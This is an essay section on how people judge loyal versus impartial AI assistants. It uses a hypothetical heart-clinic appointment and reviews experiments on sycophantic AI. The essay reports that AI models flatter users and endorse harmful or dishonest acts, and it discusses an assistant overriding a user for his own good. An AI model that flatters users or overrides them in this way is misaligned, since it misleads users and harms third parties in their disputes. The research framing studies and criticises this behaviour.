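*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing an assistant that has to choose between its user and somebody else. In one experiment, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI that either endorsed what they had done or did not. In another, 804 people imagined being in a quarrel in which most outsiders thought they were at fault, then read a single AI reply that either endorsed their actions or did not.

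In both experiments, participants trusted the AI more when it took their side. They also rated its answers about 9% higher and were more willing to use it again. But after the live conversations, participants whose AI had taken their side rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends to the other person in the quarrel.

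So users do seem to reward an assistant for siding with them, as predicted. But the AI that took their side also told them they were right, and Bostyn and colleagues found that people trust those who agree with them. An assistant could be loyal without agreeing, for example by saying, "I think you were unfair to your sister, and I'll help you put it right." Cheng and colleagues did not test this kind of response.

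People may also be used to AI that takes their side. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. An even-handed assistant could look cold by comparison. Warning users about sycophancy may not solve the problem. According to *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a label changed how people saw a sycophantic AI but not its effect on them.

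An assistant that reports its user's wrongdoing goes further than one that declines to take her side. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that the user's right to privacy gives the assistant a duty not to disclose what she has told it. If people agree, the obligation account predicts that they will trust an assistant that informs on its user less unless it had a very good reason, just as Hughes's participants excused people who had one. The paper also considers machines that report on the company that made them for the benefit of users, which users should like much better. The paper is conceptual, though, and none of the experiments described here measured how people react to either kind of report.

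### One appointment and forty patients

Landes and colleagues point out that people are far more likely to ask a chatbot about duties to family than about killing one person to save several. For example, a woman called Joan might ask an AI assistant to help get her father seen at a heart clinic ahead of other patients. The clinic has one free appointment next week, and forty patients want it.

Three versions of the assistant give Joan the same help. Each drafts an accurate letter about her father's symptoms and tells her how to put him on the cancellation list. The first says it is helping because it cares about her and can tell how frightened she is. The second says the appointment should go wherever it will do the most good, and that an accurate letter will help the clinic work out where that is. The third says every patient may write to the clinic, and that it will help her make the strongest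 honest case the rules allow.

The four explanations of how people judge human helpers make different predictions about these replies, and on different measures:

| Explanation and measure | Cares about Joan | Greatest good | Fair rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation: moral goodness and trustworthiness | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Role: suitability as a companion | High | Low | Middling |
| Role: suitability to run the clinic's bookings | Low | Fairly high | High |
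| Commitment: help expected next time | High from a person, doubtful from an AI | Low | High, within the rules |
| Predictability: how well Joan can foresee its actions | Middling | Low | High |

On the obligation account, people should judge the replies equally because Joan gets the same letter each time, so no assistant has neglected her. Their judgments would differ if the assistants acted on their reasons. If the first exaggerated her father's symptoms, it would wrong the other patients, and onlookers should rate it lower, as they did the professor who favoured her cousin's daughter. If the second refused to write because a sicker patient might lose the appointment, Joan could feel that it had let her down, provided she thinks it owed her help.

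In the experiments on human helpers, impartiality reduced people's appeal as friends more than it increased their appeal as leaders. An assistant that gives the greatest-good reply should therefore lose more appeal as a companion than it gains as the clinic's booking system.

Commitment concerns whether the assistant will help with the next request. The second assistant will help only as long as her father's case is strong enough, and Daniel poses the same problem in the week when the neighbour's children are ill. The third assistant also has limits, but they don't change when someone needier turns up. The first assistant's words would be the most reassuring if they came from a friend. From an AI, they may do little for Joan's trust, and she might also wonder what the company gains from making it sound so fond of her.

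Joan can predict what the third assistant will do by reading the clinic's rules, but to predict what the second will do, she would need to know about the other patients. An assistant can follow a single principle perfectly and still seem unpredictable to someone who can't see how it applies. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song et al. (2026) describe a chatbot that always opposed the user's position. Although it never broke this rule, its opinions seemed inconsistent to users, and consistency mattered for trust.

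The third reply does well in most rows, but it has a weakness. Myers and Everett cite an earlier experiment in which people trusted someone who respected another person's wishes, even when that meant breaking a moral norm, more than someone who followed the rules when doing so caused harm. If Joan's father got much worse and the assistant kept quoting the clinic's policy, its predictability would probably stop comforting her.

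### Why reactions to people may not carry over

These predictions all assume that people judge an assistant roughly as they would judge a person who gave the same reply, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do.

People thought less of Janet because she passed over her mother, to whom she already had a tie, when she chose how to spend her weekend. The assistant had no tie to Joan before she started typing. Any obligation it has to her comes from the service it provides, so people may not see its impartiality as a betrayal. Inventing relatives for the assistant would not help, since Anthis and colleagues found that readers trusted chatbots less when the chatbots claimed to have family or friends of their own.

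An assistant also serves many people at once. A friend who spends Saturday on your problem can't spend it on anyone else's, which is largely why it matters whom she puts first. An assistant can write letters for Joan and thirty-nine other families in the same minute, so its users compete only for things outside the conversation, such as the appointment.

When they do compete, the assistant can't put all of them first. Suppose that the forty patients are equally ill, so each has a 2.5% chance of the appointment, and that an exaggerated letter makes the clinic five times as likely to pick a patient. If only Joan's father has such a letter, his chance rises to

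$$\frac{5}{5 + 39} \approx 11\%$$

If all forty families use the same assistant and it exaggerates for each of them, his chance is $5/200$, or 2.5% again, and the clinic can't trust any of the forty letters. A loyal assistant that every family uses can't give one of them the advantage that a loyal friend could. If Joan realizes this, "I'm doing this because I care about you" will sound different to her, since the next family on the list has probably read the same sentence, perhaps at the same point in the reply. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* found that a single template fitted between 83% and 90% of the AI replies in its main comparison, while human replies varied more.

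Joan's judgment of the assistant may also depend on what she thinks it is. If she sees it as a tool, its motive hardly matters, because people don't mind whether a tool is fond of them. If she sees it as the clinic's own system, she may expect it to treat all the patients alike, and if she has been confiding in it for months, she may expect it to take her side. One assistant can be all of these in an evening, since Joan might start with a form to fill in and end by telling it that she is afraid her father will die.

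Joan may also judge the assistant differently from an onlooker because she wants the appointment. In most of the research on human helpers, participants judged disputes in which they had no stake, and the people who read conversations for Anthis and colleagues had no stake in them either. Onlookers may admire an assistant for protecting the other thirty-nine patients, but Joan may look for a different assistant.

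### The experiment that is missing

No experiment described here varies the helper, the stated motive and the role together. One that did would settle more than any other single study. The helper would be a person or an AI. The motive would be care for Joan, the greatest good or fair rules. The role would be Joan's companion or the clinic's booking agent. The letter and its result would be the same in all twelve versions of the story, so participants could react only to the reasons and to who gave them.

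If the greatest-good reply lowers ratings for a human companion but not for an AI one, people would seem to want attachment from other people but not expect it from machines. If it lowers both equally, the companion role matters more than whether a human or an AI fills it. If the caring reply raises ratings much more for the human companion than for the AI, that would support the idea that people discount concern when it takes little effort to express.

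Participants should rate moral goodness, trustworthiness, predictability and suitability for the role separately, because the results for human helpers differ so much between measures. They should also decide whether to give the helper a real task of their own, since people rated a human adviser as more reliable than ChatGPT but followed advice from both about equally readily. By Zhao's calculation, detecting a difference of $d$ = 0.3 between two groups requires about 175 people in each, so twelve groups would need about 2,100. Testing whether a motive matters less for an AI than for a person would require more people.

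Half of the participants could read the story as Joan. The others could read it as the daughter of another patient on the list.

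## Whether designers should follow this distrust

If somebody ran that experiment and the participants who read the story as Joan trusted the caring assistant most, the company that makes the assistant would learn which reply wins trust. It still wouldn't know which assistant deserves that trust, because Joan can learn little from a warm reply about whether the letter is accurate, whether the assistant will help again next month, or whether its advice serves her father or the company.

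People may trust an assistant too much because it flatters everybody, or too little because it gives sound advice in an off-putting way. Before copying the traits people like in a human helper, a designer therefore needs some reason to think those preferences are good evidence of trustworthiness, or a reason to respect them even if they aren't.

### Help that people refuse

An assistant can only help people who use it. Suppose a blunt assistant gives good advice 90% of the time, but only 40 of every 100 people act on its advice. A friendlier one gives good advice 80% of the time, and 60 of every 100 people act on it. The blunt assistant leads 36 people to act on good advice and the friendlier one 48, so a designer might choose the friendlier one even if she thought its users were silly to prefer it. But the friendlier one also leads 12 people to act on bad advice, compared with 4 for the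 blunt one, so the choice depends on how much harm bad advice does.

Distrust may also reduce a helper's influence less than the ratings suggest. Landes and colleagues found that people followed a chatbot's advice about as much as a philosopher's, although they thought the philosopher more reliable. Cheng and colleagues found something similar in an experiment with 801 people, which they added when their research on flattering AI appeared in *Science* in March 2026. Participants imagined being in a quarrel and read an AI-written reply that the researchers labeled as coming from either a person or an AI. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted its morals about 1.1 points less, on a scale that runs to 7, and were less keen to ask again. But the label did not detectably affect how much the reply changed their view of the quarrel. If this is typical, distrust drives some users away but does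 not make the rest harder to sway.

People's distrust could also be accurate. There is only limited evidence that impartial or calculating people are less reliable, but an assistant's users have a separate reason to be suspicious of it, because a company controls it. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, compare the company, the assistant and the user to parents, the nanny they employ and their child. The nanny looks after the child without expecting anything back from the child, but she works under a contract with the parents. If the parents have to let her go, they will try to prepare the child because they care about the child. A company that alters or withdraws an assistant has no such concern for the user unless it is profitable. When an update stopped the companion app Replika from returning sexual advances, some users said the change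 had done them real harm, and some said it had harmed their companion.

Anyone who had doubted Replika's affection would have been right, because the company could change Replika, not because Replika was impartial or calculating. The same doubt applies to every assistant that a company can change, however affectionate it sounds. If a designer responded to users' distrust by making the assistant sound fonder of them, users would stop distrusting it even though the company could still change it.

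### The norms that come with a role

Earp and colleagues give a better reason to take people's expectations seriously. They describe four functions that relationships can serve. Care means helping because the other person needs it, without expecting a particular return. Transaction means exchanging benefits and keeping track of them. Hierarchy means one person has authority over the other, and mating covers sex and romance. Each kind of relationship calls for some of these functions and rules out others. Parents owe their children care and have authority over them. Friends owe each other care but mostly avoid tracking who has done what for whom. A parent who doesn't feed a hungry child has done something terrible, while a restaurant owner who doesn't feed someone who can't pay may have done nothing wrong. In American samples, these expectations predicted people's moral judgments better than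 genetic relatedness or social closeness did.

People bring some of their expectations of a role to an assistant that takes it on. In one example, a user tells a chatbot that he is lonely and depressed and has nobody to talk to. It replies that it can't discuss his personal life and that he should look for help elsewhere. That might be a sensible boundary for a maths tutor, but it would look like a serious fault in a mental health app. On this view, a designer needs to know what an assistant is for before deciding how partial it should be.

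Expectations also matter because people act on them. Someone who pays for an app sold as a companion may confide in it and stop looking for companionship elsewhere. If the app's developer encouraged this reliance, it has some duty not to let him down, even if his expectations were unwise.

However, Earp and colleagues stress that they are describing the norms people hold, not showing that those norms are good. Patients once expected doctors to decide for them, and now more often expect to share the decision, so an assistant modelled on the doctors whom patients trusted several decades ago would seem overbearing today. Norms also differ between places, and the same assistant may have users in many of them. In a Chinese farming community, neighbours may look after one another without counting favours, while people in a city apartment block may owe each other very little.

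An assistant also can't meet some norms. Earp and colleagues assume that present AI systems feel nothing, so a companion can do many of the things a caring friend does but can't be concerned for the user as a friend is. Designers who copy the role can therefore copy only the friend's behavior.

### Judgments made for choosing people

Moral judgments may have developed partly to help people choose human partners, who get tired, have limited time and may leave for somebody better. If so, perhaps designers have no reason to follow those judgments when building machines.

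Caviola and Greene make a broader argument of this kind, which philosophers call a debunking argument because it explains a belief in a way that undermines it. They suggest that evolution, which is not guided by morality, may have disposed us to put ourselves and those close to us first, and so to resist impartiality. People favour their own group even when researchers form the groups by something as trivial as colour preference, and other primates show similar favouritism.

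A debunking argument needs both a scientific claim that an intuition responds to some feature of a case and a moral claim that the feature doesn't matter. Almost nobody thinks it matters morally whether someone pushes the man off the footbridge by hand or drops him through a trap door, so Caviola and Greene have a good case that people's stronger objection to pushing is a mistake. They admit that the moral claim is a value judgment, though a widely shared one.

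The same argument is much weaker against partiality, because here its moral premise is that it doesn't matter whether the lonely woman is Janet's mother, and most people think it matters a great deal. Anyone who accepts that premise has already accepted impartiality and learns nothing further from the science.

Partner choice could explain why people value impartiality as easily as it explains why they value loyalty, since a reputation for fairness helps anyone who wants to lead a group or deal with strangers. If this kind of origin discredits the belief that Janet owes her mother more, it also discredits the belief that everybody's well-being counts equally. Caviola and Greene briefly allow that such arguments might also apply to psychological obstacles to rejecting utilitarianism.

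Greene answers that utilitarianism relies on reflection and a few very general premises, such as that suffering is bad. People who do better on questions whose obvious answer is wrong do tend to give more utilitarian answers to sacrificial dilemmas, although he and Caviola don't claim that this makes the theory right. But Janet can accept that suffering is bad without concluding that she should weigh a stranger's suffering equally with her mother's. That conclusion requires a further premise, which looks like another intuition.

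A designer can avoid this trouble with a narrower argument, which depends on whether the danger a judgment guards against is present rather than on where the judgment came from. Joan has reason to be wary of a friend who might leave her for someone needier, but less reason to be wary of an assistant that can help both people at once. Some of her wariness remains sensible, because the patients still compete for one appointment and the company can still change the assistant. This argument doesn't require anyone to settle whether morality is impartial.

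### Which judgments to follow

Designers who want to defer to the public have to decide which of its judgments to follow. Chen and Xie distinguish the norms people apply to a person, to an AI in the same situation, and to the AI's programmers. In their mine experiment, fewer people approved of the robot's sacrifice when the story mentioned the engineers. So a company could build a robot that does what people say a robot should do and still offend them when they learn that someone programmed it that way. Chen and Xie conclude that choosing among these norms is itself a moral decision.

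They suggest two reasons for the drop in approval. People may object to handing such a decision to a machine at all, or they may feel that programming turns a tragic exception into a standing policy. The second reason bears on Joan's letter. Many people might forgive a friend for a single lie exaggerating her father's symptoms, but a company that programs its assistant to exaggerate has decided to lie to every clinic on behalf of every user. People might well like the loyal friend and condemn the company, although nobody has tested this with letters.

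### When people prefer what misleads them

Research on flattery gives designers another reason for caution. The published version of Cheng and colleagues' work reports three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. One is the experiment on labels, and the other two are those described earlier, on an imagined quarrel and a real one. In the imagined quarrels, readers of an online forum had judged the participant's side to be at fault, and the critical reply agreed with them. Participants didn't know about the forum. The table gives the estimated effect of taking the participant's side, in points on scales that run to 7.

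| Measure | Imagined quarrel, varied tone (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, varied label (801) | Real quarrel (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

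The other person in the quarrel is also worse off when the reply is flattering. Among participants who imagined a quarrel and wrote that person a message, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one. This may be partly because flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

Participants did not seem to notice the flattery. They called the chatbot objective or fair about as often when it took their side as when it criticised them. In the experiment that varied the label, those who thought their adviser was more objective were also more influenced by flattery.

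These effects come from comparing flattery with condemnation. For the real quarrels, Cheng and colleagues told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". An even-handed friend would do neither. The researchers had no neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as approval, so the results can't show how much of the gap came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them apologetic.

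Nobody established who was at fault in the real quarrels either. Some participants who came away feeling more in the right may have been right, and some whom the chatbot condemned may have become willing to apologise when they had done nothing wrong. This objection is weaker for the imagined quarrels, because outsiders had already agreed that the participant's side was wrong. But the researchers picked quarrels in which GPT-4o had disagreed with those outsiders, so flattery was especially likely to mislead. Participants gave all their ratings straight after the reply, and nobody checked whether they later made up with anyone.

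The experiments still show that people can trust an adviser more for telling them what most outsiders think is false. A company that trains its assistant on users' ratings may therefore build a flatterer unintentionally. Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models on descriptions of harmful or dishonest acts, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a piece of work. On average, the models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a clear position. The tests ran from March to August 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

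An assistant can be loyal to users without agreeing with them, so none of this counts against loyalty itself. But if a designer measures loyalty by how much users like the assistant, an assistant that flatters them will be rated as loyal.

### Claiming to care

Earp and colleagues describe a dilemma for companies that sell companion apps. If the app often reminds users that it is a program run by a business, they may be disappointed that their friend doesn't really care about them. If it doesn't, they may come to believe that it has their interests at heart and won't betray them, and may tell it things they would otherwise keep private.

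The objection to the second course is that it deceives people about something they need to know. Frank's account would suggest that a user who believes an assistant's "I care about you" may take it as an assurance that the help will continue even when it is no longer profitable. The company has given no such assurance and may drop the service next year.

Defenders can reply that many users know what they are talking to and enjoy the conversation as a kind of fiction, just as people cry at novels without being deceived. This is a good answer for those users, but more than a quarter of the Replika users in the survey described earlier thought that AI was already sentient. Unlike novels, companion apps can also charge a monthly fee for continued access to a character.

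An assistant can be kind to Joan by telling her that waiting for a heart appointment is frightening, which is true, without claiming to be frightened too. A friendly tone may also help when an assistant has to disagree. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the AI's reply sounded like either a close friend or a neutral machine. Tone made no detectable difference to how much participants felt they were in the right. But the published estimates imply that taking participants' side raised their trust in the AI's morals by about 0.6 points when the tone was neutral and hardly at all when it was friendly. The evidence for this difference is borderline. If it holds up, designers could have an assistant give unwelcome advice in a friendly tone and lose little of users' trust.

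### Loyalty with limits

Lawyers and doctors have long had to be loyal to one person without cheating everyone else. A lawyer argues her client's case and keeps his secrets, and she doesn't drop him just because the other side deserves to win. But she may not lie to the court for him or help him forge a document. She owes him a fiduciary duty, which means she must act in his interests in the matters he has entrusted to her and not let her own interests interfere. He can rely on this duty even if he doesn't think she is fond of him, because she could lose her licence for breaking it.

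The assistant behaved rather like this when it helped Joan make the strongest honest case within the clinic's rules. Joan knows who it is working for, and the ban on exaggeration protects the other thirty-nine patients without the assistant having to decide which of them is sickest.

A lawyer can be partial because the other side usually has a lawyer too, and a judge decides between them. In Joan's case the clinic compares the patients, as a judge would. But if Joan asks for help in a quarrel with her sister, nobody in the conversation speaks for the sister. The flattery experiments studied this situation, and an assistant that acted like a lawyer in it would do harm. It would do better to act like a family doctor, who is on the patient's side and still tells him to stop smoking.

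The professional model also addresses conflicts of interest, a danger separate from impartiality. Earp and colleagues point out that a patient who sees a doctor may also be dealing with an insurer whose interests differ from both of theirs. We expect the doctor to put the patient first when the insurer would rather save money. An assistant is less able to do this, because the company that profits from it also writes its rules. A company that promised loyalty but took payment for recommending hotels would break the part of the duty that matters most to users.

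The company also serves all forty families, whereas a law firm generally can't act for both sides of a dispute. The comparison with a lawyer holds only if the assistant keeps each family's conversation private from the others and makes the same honest effort for all of them.

Somebody must also decide what the limits are. Earp and colleagues note that we expect subordinates to refuse unlawful or unethical orders, and argue that designers ought to build similar limits into assistants. They add that users can often get around such limits, that the limits usually constrain users but not designers, and that people disagree about what they should be. But a company can publish a rule against exaggerating symptoms, and clinics and patients can then argue about it before anyone writes a letter.

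A harder case is an assistant that overrules its user for his own good, for example by locking a door so that a frail man doesn't fall on the steps. Earp and colleagues suggest letting competent users decide in advance whether to allow this, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. The same approach might work for flattery if a user, while calm, instructed his assistant to tell him whenever he seems to be in the wrong, and not to let him cancel the instruction during an argument.

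### Different conduct for different roles

Designers could instead make an assistant's conduct depend on its role, so that a companion takes the user's side and a booking system treats everyone alike. This fits the finding that people want partiality from friends but much less from leaders, and follows naturally from Earp and colleagues' account of relationships.

It is harder to apply to a general assistant, whose role can change within one conversation. A company could also choose whichever role suited it, calling the assistant a friend when selling subscriptions and just a tool when something went wrong. Joan may want a companion that would lie to the clinic for her, but the other patients never agreed to any role, and her wishes give them no reason to put up with the lying.

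An assistant's role seems a better guide to how it should treat its user than to how it should treat everyone else. A companion can reasonably be warmer than a booking system, spend longer on Joan's worries and remember her father's name, but neither should send the clinic a false letter.

### Predictability instead of affection

An assistant might provide some of the reassurance people get from a helper's affection by making clear what it will do, what it will refuse and what could make it stop. A rule the helper really can't break would also address the partner's worry in the envelope game that the helper will stop helping if the temptation is large enough.

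People can also test whether an assistant follows a rule. A consumer group could send it the same request from a thousand accounts, half of them belonging to people who pay more, and compare the letters it writes. This method can't test whether an assistant is fond of its users. Cheng and colleagues recommend that regulators require companies to check models for flattery before release, which would be a similar test.

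Predictability can't be the only aim, because an assistant that always takes the user's side is perfectly predictable. Predictability is also less useful to a lonely person than to someone filling in a form. And users can rely on a rule only as long as the company is willing to keep it. Replika's users could predict its behaviour quite well until the update. A company that wanted people to rely on its rules would have to give them notice before changing any, and perhaps keep the old version running for those in the middle of something important, such as waiting for a heart appointment.
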